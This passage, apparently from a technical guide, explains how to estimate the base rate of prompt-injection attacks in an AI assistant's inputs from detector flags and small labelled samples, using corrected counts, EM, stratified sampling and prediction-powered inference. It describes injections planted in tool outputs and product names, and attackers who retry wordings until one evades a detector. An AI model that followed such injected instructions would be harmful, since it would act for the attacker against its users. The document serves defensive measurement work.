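At an FPR of 1.3%, the estimate would be negative. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) explains that the expected share of positive results must lie between the FPR and the TPR. A flagged share below the FPR therefore means either chance variation in the sample or an FPR that is wrong for the channel. Operators often replace negative estimates with zero. If they do this every day and then average the results, they overestimate the base rate, so it is better to average first.

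The formula also fails if the TPR equals the FPR, because the detector then flags attacks and benign inputs at the same rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), which applies the formula to language models that grade text, warns that it becomes unstable when the two rates are close. For example, at an FPR of 1% on AgentDojo, PIGuard caught only 2.1% of injections. Dividing by the difference of 1.1 percentage points would multiply any error in the flagged share by about 90, compared with 1.1 for the detector in the running example.

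### Why the false-positive rate matters most

The corrected count has three inputs, and an error in each has a different effect. Differentiating the formula shows how far the estimate moves for a small error:

- an error in q moves it by 1/(TPR − FPR) times the error;
- an error in the FPR moves it by −(1 − π)/(TPR − FPR) times the error;
- an error in the TPR moves it by −π/(TPR − FPR) times the error.

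An error in the FPR therefore has (1 − π)/π times the effect of an equal error in the TPR. This ratio is 99 in the example's chat channel, 999 in email and about 124,000 on web pages. The next table shows what happens if the operator assumes a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, but one of them is wrong.

| Channel | True base rate | Estimate if the TPR is really 80% | Estimate if the FPR is really 1.1% |
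|---|---:|---:|---:|
| User chat | 1% | 0.89% | 1.11% |
| Email | 0.1% | 0.089% | 0.21% |
| Web pages | 8 per million | 7 per million | 1,130 per million |

Overstating the TPR by ten percentage points lowers each estimate by about a tenth. Understating the FPR by a tenth of a percentage point raises the chat estimate by a similar proportion, but it doubles the email estimate and makes the estimate for web pages about 140 times the true rate.

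*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels a daily sample of content to estimate the share of views that went to rule-breaking material. If 0.1% of views are violations, and the model has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.1%, the uncorrected estimate is 90% too high. The team therefore writes the model's instructions to minimise false positives, subject to a minimum TPR. As a rule of thumb, they apply the correction once the FPR reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the example's email channel, the FPR is 92% of the flagged share, so the correction is essential.

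The correction works well when the thing being counted is common. In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security vulnerabilities in add-on skills for AI agents, the classifier flagged 26.1% of skills. With a TPR of 82.5% and an FPR of 5.8%, the corrected share was 26.5%. The FPR came from only 137 benign skills, so it could easily be off by two points, but an FPR two points higher would lower the estimate only to 24.5%. The same two-point error in the email channel would shift the estimate by about 2.6 points, or 26 times the true base rate.

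#### How many benign inputs the estimate needs

More traffic reduces the sampling error in q but not the error in the FPR. Even with unlimited traffic to score, the operator would have to measure the FPR on about 310,000 independent benign emails to estimate email's base rate of 0.1% to within ±0.04 percentage points at 95% confidence. For web pages, an estimate within ±8 per million would require about 750 million benign pages.

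A stricter threshold makes the base rate easier to estimate. When attacks are rare, the error from measuring the FPR is roughly proportional to √FPR/TPR, so giving up some detection for a much lower FPR reduces it. At the TPR of 65.3% and FPR of 0.1% that Jacob and colleagues reported, the same precision in email requires about 59,000 benign messages. The best threshold for estimating a base rate can therefore differ from the best one for blocking, and an operator can apply both to the same scores.

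#### Correcting within a narrower group

Another approach is to apply the correction only where positives are common. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) used Jev, one of the detectors in the eBay study, to count pregnancies documented in police reports of road crashes. Only about one report in a thousand documented a pregnancy, so even a very small FPR would have produced more false positives than true cases. The study therefore corrected the count only among reports that passed a first screening, 78.2% of which were true cases.

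The Common Crawl study also has a filtered subset on which an error in the detector's FPR would add far fewer false counts. Of the 20,350 pages that matched a suspicious phrase, about 48% contained a real injection. Understating the FPR by 0.1 percentage points would make the corrected count too high by about 12 on those pages, but by about 1.3 million over all 1.2 billion addresses. The FPR would have to be measured on harmless pages that also matched a phrase, and it would probably be well above 1% because those pages include tutorials and source code. The count would leave out every injection that the phrase search missed.

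### Several classes at once

In Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, the corrected count appears in a form that handles any number of classes. Their method, black-box shift estimation, needs a confusion matrix, which records how often the detector assigns each label to inputs of each true class. For two classes, the equation is:

(q, 1 − q) = C · (π, 1 − π)

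The first row of the matrix C contains the TPR and the FPR, and the second contains 1 − TPR and 1 − FPR. Multiplying out the first row gives the equation for q above. Solving for π requires inverting C, which is possible if its determinant, TPR − FPR, isn't zero. The inverse gives exactly the corrected count.

Lipton and colleagues proved that the estimate converges to the true class shares as the samples grow, provided that C is invertible, the labelled data include every class, and only the class shares have changed. The detector's scores don't have to be calibrated, because the method uses only its decisions and how often each is wrong. Lipton and colleagues later learned that epidemiologists had used a version of the estimator in 1966.

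Extra classes are useful for email, where phishing can set off an injection detector. Suppose a detector labels each message as injection, phishing or ordinary, with these error rates:

| True class | Labelled injection | Labelled phishing | Labelled ordinary |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Injection | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Phishing | 10% | 85% | 5% |
| Ordinary | 1% | 1% | 98% |

A phishing campaign raises phishing from 1% to 3% of messages, while injections stay at 0.1%. The share labelled as injections rises from 1.18% to 1.36%. An operator who treats everything except injections as one benign class, and uses the false positive rate from before the campaign, would estimate that injections had tripled to 0.3%. The three-class version also uses the share labelled as phishing, which rises from 1.8% to 3.5%. This accounts for the extra injection flags, so the estimate stays at the correct 0.1%.

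### The expectation-maximization method

A corrected count treats a score of 0.51 and a score of 0.99 as the same flag. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, described a method that uses the scores themselves. It applies a general technique called expectation-maximization (EM), alternating between estimating the hidden labels and re-estimating the base rate.

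The method starts from scores calibrated at a known base rate, π₀, and goes through these steps:

1. Set the first estimate of π to π₀.
2. Correct every score for the current estimate, using the odds formula for a new base rate from the section on thresholds.
3. Average the corrected probabilities and use the result as the new estimate of π.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

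Suppose the detector was calibrated on equal numbers of attacks and benign emails, and five new emails score 0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. In the first iteration π is still 50%, so the corrected probabilities equal the scores and average 36%. In the second iteration the odds of an attack before scoring are 0.36/0.64, or 0.5625, instead of 1. The email that scored 0.9 has a likelihood ratio of 9, so its odds are 9 × 0.5625, or about 5.1, and its corrected probability is 0.84.

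| Score | First iteration (π = 50%) | Second iteration (π = 36%) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| **New estimate of π** | **36%** | **29%** |

The estimate keeps falling and settles at about 20%, or one attack among the five emails. At that value, the average corrected probability equals the base rate used to calculate it. It is also the value of π that makes the five scores most probable. (Five emails are far too few for a real estimate.)

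Saerens and colleagues compared this method with the confusion-matrix method on artificial data. They trained a small neural network on 500 examples of each class, then applied it to test sets of 1,000 examples in which the share of one class varied. They averaged the results over ten runs.

| True share | EM | Confusion matrix |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% |
| 20% | 21.4% | 24.2% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% |
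| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% |

EM was more accurate at the extremes, but both methods overestimated low shares and underestimated high ones. The confusion-matrix method probably did so because its error rates came from the training data, on which classifiers usually make fewer mistakes. An operator should measure the error rates on data that was not used to train the detector. The lowest share in the test was a hundred times the base rate in the example's email channel, and an overestimate of 4.7 points would make any estimate for email useless.

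#### Why calibration matters

Expectation-maximisation (EM) treats the classifier's scores as true probabilities, so miscalibrated scores produce a wrong base rate. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) analyses a classifier that returns only two scores. The error in the estimated base rate grows in proportion to the miscalibration and to the distance between the true class share and the share in training. When a detector is trained on half attacks and used where attacks are rare, that distance is almost as large as it can be for that training mix.

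If a detector classifies 95% of attacks and 95% of benign inputs correctly and its calibration set is balanced, it should return an attack probability of 0.95 for inputs it flags and 0.05 for the rest. If it returns 0.96 and 0.04, EM estimates a base rate of about 1.2% in a channel where the true rate is 0.1%. If it returns 0.94 and 0.06, EM estimates zero. Neither error would affect the estimate on traffic with equal numbers of attacks and benign inputs, so a balanced test can't reveal the problem.

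Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, studied how to calibrate scores for this purpose. Temperature scaling, a popular method, makes a model more or less confident by dividing its raw outputs by a single number, but can leave one class's probabilities too high on average. Alexandari et al. obtained better estimates with methods that also add a correction for each class. With two classes, this amounts to Platt scaling, which uses labelled data to fit a slope and an intercept to the log-odds of the scores.

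Alexandari and colleagues also recommend setting π₀ to the average calibrated score on the labelled data, instead of the share of attacks there. Suppose half the labelled inputs are attacks but the scores average 52%. If π₀ is 50%, EM's estimate moves away from 50% even on traffic with the same mix. Setting π₀ to 52% prevents this false change. They also proved that the likelihood has no lower local maxima where EM could get stuck, a possibility that Saerens and colleagues had left open.

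In tests on images, EM with well-calibrated scores generally did better than black-box shift estimation. Garg and colleagues attributed this to the information that a confusion matrix discards, and found that EM's mean squared error could be two to ten times lower. They also proved that EM converges on the correct base rates if the scores are calibrated and the confusion matrix is invertible. EM's advantage would be smaller for a guardrail whose scores bunch near 0 and 1, as those of Shire and Kim's best detector did on hard-benign prompts, because such scores contain little more information than a binary flag.

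### A lower bound from clean traffic

Both methods need labelled attacks, to measure the TPR or to calibrate the scores. Mixture-proportion estimation needs only a sample of traffic and a clean reference sample, meaning inputs from the same channel that contain no attacks. Let F be the distribution of the traffic, F₀ the distribution of clean inputs and H the unknown distribution of attacks:

F = (1 − π)·F₀ + π·H

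Take any set of inputs A, such as all emails that score below 0.1, and write F(A) for the share of traffic in that set. The attacks can only add to that share, so F(A) is at least (1 − π)·F₀(A). Rearranging gives π ≥ 1 − F(A)/F₀(A). This holds for every set, and the set with the smallest ratio gives the best bound:

π ≥ 1 − min F(A)/F₀(A)

The method is to find kinds of input that are less common in the traffic than in the clean sample, because attacks must have taken their place. If A contains everything the detector passes, F(A) is 1 − q and F₀(A) is 1 − FPR. With a flagged share q of 1.2% and an FPR of 1%, the base rate must be at least 1 − 98.8/99, or 0.20%, compared with 0.22% from the corrected count. The bound equals the corrected count with a TPR of 100%, so it can only be too low.

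#### What makes the bound tight

The bound equals the true base rate if some set contains clean inputs but no attacks. Suppose 80% of clean emails score below 0.1 and no attacks do. If the base rate is 0.22%, then 79.82% of traffic scores below 0.1. Dividing that by 80% gives the clean share of traffic, 99.78%, and the remaining 0.22% is the base rate.

The bound is below the true base rate if some attacks are indistinguishable from clean inputs. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) shows that no method can avoid this without further assumptions, because the traffic is the same whether some clean-looking inputs are counted as benign or as attacks. If 30% of injections are polite requests with the same distribution as ordinary business email, the method detects only the other 70%, so it estimates a true base rate of 0.1% as 0.07%.

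The usual assumption is irreducibility, which *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) defines, in effect, as the condition that the unknown distribution isn't a mixture containing the known one. For a guardrail, this means no fixed fraction of the attacks is distributed exactly like clean inputs.

Attacks can still appear at every score. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives an example of two bell curves with different means, where the known distribution is at least as spread out as the unknown one. If the known distribution is clean inputs and the unknown one is attacks, attacks become vanishingly rare relative to clean inputs at one end of the scale. But few inputs may score near that end, so an operator would need a lot of traffic to use them. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu,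 Fjeldsted and colleagues, 2023) offers a weaker condition and a resampling method that adapts existing estimators to it.

In a finite sample, a search over many small sets will find some that are underrepresented in the traffic by chance. If a set contains about 100 inputs in each sample, a shortfall of 20 could easily be due to chance, but treating it as real would imply that a fifth of the traffic is malicious. An operator can limit the search to large sets defined by a single score, such as all inputs that score below a given threshold, and allow a margin for sampling error.

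The reference sample also has to be free of attacks. If an operator uses last month's traffic, which already contained attacks, the method estimates roughly the increase since then. Mail between colleagues may contain few attacks, but it lacks the newsletters and invoices that strangers send, so the method could count those as attacks.

### When the benign text changes too

The corrected count, black-box shift estimation and EM all assume label shift, while mixture-proportion estimation needs only the benign inputs to stay the same. Lipton and colleagues justify assuming label shift by noting that an outbreak makes pneumonia more common but doesn't change how it looks on an X-ray. The assumption is plausible for one mailbox over a few weeks, but much less so between email and tool outputs, whose benign text differs in ways that change the FPR.

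An FPR measured elsewhere can therefore produce a positive estimated attack rate for traffic that contains no attacks. The next table applies the corrected count to harmless inputs from earlier sections, so the true base rate is zero in every row.

| Detector | Source of the assumed FPR | Harmless inputs scored | Flagged | Estimated attack rate |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| ProtectAI v2 | Business email (1.2%) | AgentDojo outputs | 30.1% | At least 29% |
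| ProtectAI v2 | Business email (1.2%) | τ-bench outputs | 66.9% | At least 66% |
| MTK on Llama-2 | Dolly prompts (5%) | ToxicChat prompts | 23.6% | 20% |
| MTK on Llama-3 | Dolly prompts (5%) | ToxicChat prompts | 11.6% | 7.5% |
| MTK on Llama-2 | ToxicChat prompts (5%) | Other ToxicChat prompts | 5.4% | 0.8% |

The first two estimates assume a TPR of 100%, and a lower TPR would raise them. The MTK rows use the average detection rates that Tehabsim and colleagues measured for jailbreaks at the same thresholds. When they set the threshold on an equally small sample of ToxicChat prompts, the FPR was lower, so the size of the Dolly sample doesn't explain the difference.

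The last row uses data from a single source, and the estimate is still eight times the base rate assumed for email. The measured FPR comes from only 500 prompts, so chance could easily explain an error of this size. On Llama-3, the same procedure flagged 3.2% of harmless prompts, which would have made the estimated base rate negative.

More sophisticated methods have the same problem. EM counts harmless tool outputs as attacks if they receive high scores. Mixture-proportion estimation with clean email as the reference would also estimate that at least 29% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs are attacks. The lower bound from this method is valid only when the reference comes from the same channel as the traffic being measured.

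#### Checking the assumption

An operator can test whether label shift holds by calculating the corrected count at several thresholds. Suppose a detector has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% at a loose threshold, and 65% and 0.1% at a strict one. On a new channel, it flags 1.2% of inputs at the loose threshold and 0.12% at the strict one. The loose threshold gives a base rate of 0.22%, while the strict one gives 0.03%. If 0.22% of inputs were attacks, the detector should have flagged about 0.25% at the strict threshold. The disagreement suggests that the detector's error rates have changed. The flag rates would be exactly the same if the channel had no attacks and the FPR were one-fifth higher at both thresholds.

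*Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) proposes a similar check, which compares the estimates of two independent classifiers and favours the assumption under which they agree. Under covariate shift, one alternative to label shift, inputs with the same score are equally likely to be malicious in every channel, so the base rate is the average calibrated score. For the five emails above, that is 36%, compared with 20% under label shift. When *Calibrate-Extrapolate* applied classifiers to a new data set without new labels, the choice of assumption caused far more uncertainty than sampling error did.

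Agreement doesn't prove that the assumption holds, because a batch of security articles that quote real injections could score like attacks at every threshold and on both detectors. The covariate shift assumption may fail too, since scores aren't always comparable across channels. A partial remedy is to treat security articles, or another troublesome kind of harmless text, as a separate class in the confusion matrix. This only works if the detector's outputs can distinguish that class from attacks.

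The same choice arises in recent studies that use LLMs as judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the corrected count for judges and its sampling error, but treats the judge's error rates as fixed. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that reusing one calibration set for several models requires the judge to err at the same rate on each.

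*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had to rely on such an assumption. It used an LLM judge with a TPR of 87.1% and an FPR of 3.2% to look for similar comments in 65,704 pairs from reviews of scientific papers. Those error rates came from labelled pairs that all involved AI reviews, but the study also applied them to pairs of human reviews, an assumption it describes as plausible but untested. The FPR was based on just three errors in 94 pairs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%. The study accounted for this sampling error by recalculating its estimates with simulated error rates, which widens the interval but can't correct for a judge that behaves differently on human reviews.

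### What flags can show without a borrowed false-positive rate

An operator who doesn't know the FPR can still calculate an upper limit. The corrected count is highest when the FPR is zero, so:

π ≤ q/TPR

In the example with two thresholds, the strict one flagged 0.12% of inputs at a TPR of 65%, so the base rate is at most about 0.18%. The loose threshold gives an upper limit of 1.3%. Strict thresholds usually give tighter limits because they produce fewer false alarms.

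Such a limit can be enough to decide against blocking. At a cost ratio of 100, blocking with the running example's detector is worthwhile only above about 111 attacks per million inputs. If the strict threshold flags fewer than 72 inputs per million, the operator can tell, without knowing any FPR for the new channel, that the base rate is too low for blocking to be worthwhile.

The limit depends on the TPR for the attacks that actually arrive. If the strict threshold catches only 20% of them, the limit should have been 0.6% instead of 0.18%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that an LLM judge found only about a fifth of the defects in conversations with customer-facing agents. If such a judge flags 10% of cases, the true share could be between 29% and 56%, depending on its exact error rates. These figures are only illustrative, because the study measured detection per type of defect,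 not per conversational turn. In one of its data sets the judge flagged nothing, and the study concludes that, without human labels, a rate of zero from such a judge sets no limit on the true rate.

Changes in a channel's base rate are easier to estimate than its level. If the TPR and FPR stay the same, the change in the base rate is the change in q divided by TPR − FPR, so a small error in the FPR hardly matters. A rise in flagged emails from 1.2% to 1.5% would mean about 0.34 percentage points more attacks. But the same rise could come from a new ticketing system or an update to the detector, as probably happened with Cloudflare's jump in malicious email. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues don't trust a sudden increase until they have relabelled the same items and experts have checked those that most affect the estimate. They also measure the model's error rates on a random subset of each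 day's sample, because rates from a conveniently chosen test set may not apply to what users see.

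## Using a small number of labels to check the estimate

People who read a sample of the inputs can tell whether a rise in flags comes from more attacks or from new kinds of harmless text, which detector scores alone can't show. How many inputs they have to read depends mostly on how rare attacks are and how the operator picks the sample.

### What a random sample can rule out

Suppose reviewers label n randomly chosen inputs and find no attacks. If the base rate is π, the chance of that result is (1 − π)^n, which falls to 5% when π is about 3/n. The operator can therefore be 95% confident that the base rate is below 3/n. With 300 clean chat messages the bound is 1%, and with 3,000 clean emails it is 0.1%.

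Ruling out a rate of 8 injections per million web pages would require reading more than 370,000 pages and finding no injections. At 30 seconds a page, that would take about 3,100 hours. If the true rate were exactly 8 per million, a sample of that size would contain three injections on average, so it probably wouldn't be clean.

However, the operator may not need such a tight bound. At a cost ratio of 100, blocking with the example detector is worthwhile only above about 111 attacks per million inputs, and a sample of 27,000 pages with no attacks would show that the rate is lower.

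Meta publishes bounds of this kind for rare violations on Facebook and Instagram. Its reviewers label a sample of content views to estimate prevalence, the share of views that went to content breaking a given rule. If the sample contains too few violations to estimate prevalence, Meta gives only a 95% upper limit. Its example is a limit of 0.04%. With a simple random sample, that limit would take about 7,500 views without a violation.

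Meta counts views because a post that a million people see does more harm than one that nobody sees. The equivalent for an assistant is to sample from the text it reads, so that a page it fetches 100 times counts 100 times.

### Sampling by score

Reviewers who label a random sample of emails spend nearly all their time on messages that nobody would suspect. The operator can instead have them label a large share of the high-scoring emails and a small share of the low-scoring ones, then weight each attack they find by the inverse of its chance of selection. For example, if reviewers read one in ten emails in a score band, each attack they find there counts as ten.

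Suppose a company receives a million emails in a month and reviewers label 1,000 from each of three bands.

| Score | Emails | Chance of selection | Attacks found | Weight | Estimated attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Above 0.9 | 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 85 | 10 | 850 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 90,000 | 1 in 90 | 1 | 90 | 90 |
| Below 0.1 | 900,000 | 1 in 900 | 0 | 900 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 86 | | 940 |

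The estimated base rate is 0.094%. Without the weights it would be 86 out of 3,000, or 2.9%, which is about 30 times too high.

If one of the 1,000 emails sampled from the lowest band had been an attack, it would have represented 900 attacks, as many as 90 attacks found in the top band's sample, and the estimate would have almost doubled to 0.184%. Discarding it as a fluke would bias the estimate. If the bands, from highest to lowest, really contain 850, 120 and 30 attacks, the lowest band's sample will include an attack in about one month out of 30. The estimate will be far too high in that month and slightly too low in most others, so it is right on average.

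With those true numbers, the estimate has a standard error of 0.021 percentage points, compared with 0.058 for a random sample of 3,000 labels. A random sample would need about 22,000 labels to be as precise. The lowest band contains 3% of the attacks but accounts for about 60% of the remaining variance.

Finding no attacks in a sample from that band is also weak evidence that it contains none. By the 3/n rule, if 1,000 sampled emails are all clean, the band's attack rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 2,700 attacks among the 900,000 emails. A confidence interval computed as if the band had no attacks will therefore be too narrow.

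YouTube uses score bands to estimate the share of views that go to rule-breaking videos. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), an assessment commissioned by Google, tested the approach on an invented population with a true rate of 0.2%. The lowest-risk band had 80% of the views and a rate of 0.05%, but received just over half of the 4,000 labels. The standard deviation of the estimate was 0.054 percentage points, compared with about 0.071 for a random sample of the same size. Splitting the four scored bands into eight lowered the standard deviation only to 0.052.

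YouTube also has a fifth band for videos without a score. A guardrail needs a similar band for inputs that the detector couldn't process, such as images or very long documents, because attacks in those inputs would otherwise never be selected for labeling.

Pinterest samples items with probability proportional to their views multiplied by a risk score. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, using the score raised the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Using the fourth power of the score raised the share to 20%, but the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score because a few items with very large weights dominated every estimate.

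### Combining the detector's verdicts with human labels

Prediction-powered inference takes the share of all inputs that the detector flags and corrects it with a small labelled sample. For each labelled input, it subtracts the detector's verdict from the human label, where 1 means attack and 0 means benign, and then adds the average of these differences to the flagged share.

Suppose the detector flags 1.09% of a million emails. Reviewers label a random sample of 3,000 and find three attacks, while the detector flagged 33 emails in the same sample. The average difference is (3 − 33)/3,000, or −1.00 percentage points. Adding this to 1.09% gives an estimated base rate of 0.09%.

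The method is unbiased however bad the detector is, but in this case it is less precise than ignoring the detector. The sample could easily have contained 20 or 40 false alarms instead of 30, and each one moves the estimate as much as an attack does. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version with a tuning weight, λ, that solves this problem:

estimate = λ × (flagged share of unlabelled inputs) + average of (label − λ × verdict) over labelled inputs

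At λ = 0 the formula doesn't use the detector, and at λ = 1 it is the basic method. For the example detector, the best λ is close to the precision of a flag, about 0.48 in chat and 0.08 in email. The next table shows how many labels each version needs to match 1,000 labels from a plain random sample, assuming plenty of unlabelled traffic.

| Channel | Labels needed at λ = 1 | Labels needed at the best λ |
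|---|---:|---:|
| User chat | 1,090 | 580 |
| Email | 10,000 | 930 |
| Web pages | 1.2 million | 999 |

With the right weight, the method saves two-fifths of the labels in chat but almost none on web pages, where a flag is too weak a predictor of whether a page is malicious. A detector with fewer false alarms helps more. At the rates that Jacob and colleagues reported, the method would save about a quarter of the labels in email. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for planning such samples and warns that people who treat predictions as true labels will collect too small a sample. In every application in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, the interval based on predictions alone missed the true value.

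*Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) combines the correction with selective sampling. Its method labels one input at a time, favours those for which a model's predictions are least certain, and can update the model after each label. On eight data sets, it nearly always used labels more efficiently than an earlier method that went through the inputs in a fixed order, labelling or skipping each one. In comparisons with simpler methods, including uniform random sampling, the extra adaptivity sometimes made results worse.

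Favouring uncertain inputs when choosing what to label is risky for a guardrail. Detectors can miss attacks with high confidence, as the larger Prompt Guard 2 did in the eBay study, and these attacks are the least likely to be selected. Wu and colleagues' method stays unbiased because every unlabelled input has some chance of selection, but a confidently missed attack would again have a very large weight.

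### Error rates from inputs with known labels

Some operators can't read their users' messages. Meta's prevalence figures, for instance, leave out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct. Such an operator can still measure the detector's error rates on inputs whose labels it already knows, then use those rates to correct the detector's count on unlabelled traffic.

To measure the FPR, the operator needs inputs that are benign by construction. An agent's tool calls can be replayed in a clean environment, as Liu did. For email, the operator can use messages archived before anyone connected an LLM to a mailbox, since nobody had a reason to plant instructions for an LLM then. But old mail lacks recent newsletters, automated notices and discussions of AI, so the measured FPR may be too low, which would inflate the estimated base rate.

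To estimate the TPR, the operator can plant test attacks in copies of real inputs. Liu did this in τ-bench by adding instructions to product names, which a marketplace seller could plausibly write. He then ran the same tool calls with and without the attacks and labelled an output as malicious if it differed from the clean version. Searching for the planted text would have been less reliable, because a tool may rearrange text before returning it.

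A detector usually catches a larger share of planted attacks than of new ones. Testers often take planted attacks from public collections, which developers may also have used to train the detector. A real attacker can also try different wordings against the detector and send only one that passes, so Liu treats detection rates on fixed attacks as upper bounds.

Even without such an attacker, the result depends heavily on what the tester plants and where. At an FPR of 1%, the detector Wolf Defender caught 90.8% of the injections in τ-bench and 73.8% of those in AgentDojo, but only 3.5% of those in BIPIA. AgentDojo's attacks are all requests for an action, such as sending money, while BIPIA's also include requests to do an unrelated task or change the style of an answer. Changing the attack templates in AgentDojo lowered Prompt Guard 1's TPR from 9.5% to 1.5% but raised Wolf Defender's to 83.9%.

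Even so, if the TPR on real attacks is half the rate measured on planted ones, the corrected count underestimates the base rate by only about half.

### When reviewers make mistakes

Two people labelled 200 prompts for Shire and Kim and disagreed about only one. That is excellent agreement, but the 0.5% disagreement rate is still five times the base rate in the example's email channel and more than 600 times the rate on web pages. The prompts were harder to judge than most email, so reviewers of ordinary email might disagree less often.

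If reviewers wrongly label one harmless email in 1,000 as an attack, a random sample will contain about as many false attacks as real ones. In the three-band example, the same error rate would produce an average of one false attack in the lowest band, adding 900 attacks to the estimate.

Rechecking every input that a reviewer labels as an attack is a remedy that takes little work, because few inputs get that label. In that example, reviewers would recheck only 86 of 3,000 emails. When an estimate is unusual, Dobi and colleagues start by sending experts the violations that affect it most. Meta may have two people review a sample and a third settle any disagreements. Khodayari and colleagues' two reviewers resolved disagreements by discussion.

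The operator can measure how often reviewers miss attacks by planting known attacks in the review queue without telling the reviewers which they are. Rechecking only the inputs they labeled malicious can't find the attacks they missed.

A change in how reviewers work can also look like a change in the base rate. Meta, quoted in Social Media Today, attributed higher measured prevalence of nudity, graphic violence and bullying largely to better reviewer training and new review procedures. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024) also records an increase in an earlier figure for violent and graphic content, from 0.05–0.06% of views to about 0.07%.

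OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages, and 0.07% of users active in a given week, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It warns that small differences in measurement can change such figures considerably. Experts may also disagree on the labels. Clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable, though that is a different task from detecting symptoms.

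### How precise the base rate has to be

A tenfold error in the base rate changes the likelihood-ratio cutoff by a factor of about ten, but the harm from that error depends on the detector's ROC curve.

Suppose the scores of harmless emails follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and those of attacks follow one with the same width and a mean of 3.61. The ROC curve is then:

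TPR = Φ(3.61 + Φ⁻¹(FPR))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The ROC curve passes through the example detector's operating point, a TPR of 90% at an FPR of 1%. The next table shows the results for email when the true base rate is 0.1% and the cost ratio is 100, but the operator sets the threshold for a different base rate. Costs are in units of one false alarm.

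| Assumed base rate | Likelihood-ratio cutoff | FPR | TPR | Cost per million emails |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 1 | 3.6% | 96.5% | 39,300 |
| 0.2% | 5 | 1.2% | 91.3% | 20,900 |
| 0.1% (correct) | 10 | 0.73% | 87.8% | 19,500 |
| 0.05% | 20 | 0.42% | 83.5% | 20,700 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.10% | 70.1% | 30,900 |

A twofold error in the base rate, in either direction, raises the cost by only 6% to 8%. A tenfold overestimate doubles the cost, and a tenfold underestimate raises it by 59%. Allowing every email would cost 100,000, so the detector is still worth using in all five cases.

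An operator can therefore aim for an estimate within a factor of two of the true rate. A random sample needs to contain about eight attacks for that, because the standard error of the logarithm of a count k is roughly 1/√k, and 1.96/√8 is close to the logarithm of 2. Reviewers would have to read about 800 chat messages, 8,000 emails or a million web pages to find that many.

Real ROC curves can be steeper than this smooth one. For one family of jailbreaks in Tehabsim and colleagues' study, a small increase in the FPR raised the share of attacks caught from 11% to 100%. Where the curve is that steep, the operator should check how the detector performs on each kind of attack at every base rate that the labels leave plausible.

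### Channels with few labels

An operator with many small channels, such as an agent's 20 tools, may have only a few hundred labels for each. A hierarchical prior lets these channels share information. It treats their base rates as draws from one common distribution and estimates that distribution from all the channels together. With a beta distribution, a standard choice for rates, the estimate for one channel is:

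(a + attacks found) / (a + b + inputs labelled)

The values a and b describe the common distribution. Its mean is a/(a + b), and the prior carries as much weight as a + b labelled inputs. The more similar the channels' rates are, the larger a + b is, and the more each channel's estimate depends on the common mean rather than on its own labels.

Suppose a is 2 and b is 1,998, so the mean is 0.1%. A tool with no attacks among 500 labelled outputs gets an estimate of 2/2,500, or 0.08%, which is more plausible than zero. A tool with 60 attacks among 20,000 outputs gets 0.28%, close to its observed rate of 0.3%.

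Pooling can hide the fact that attackers have singled out one channel. If a third tool has three attacks among 500 outputs, its own rate is 0.6%, but the pooled estimate is 0.2%. The operator should label more of that tool's outputs before setting a threshold. Pooling also helps only when the channels are reasonably alike. Twenty mailboxes in one company could share a prior, but chat and web pages should not, because their rates differ more than a thousandfold in the running example.

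### Updating the estimate as rates change

Base rates can change substantially within months. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) shows that the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.15–0.16% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributes the rise to real-world events. Over the same period, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% after Meta used LLMs to close gaps in enforcement. A new mail filter could similarly change the base rate in a mailbox.

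If a company repeats the three-band sample of 3,000 emails every month, it has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise of roughly 85% from one month to the next. That sensitivity is probably enough in the example, since even a twofold error in the base rate adds less than 8% to the cost. Pinterest wants to detect much smaller changes. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each policy area, Dobi and colleagues can detect relative changes of 5% to 6.5% between weeks. They can pool labels over a week when violations are very rare.

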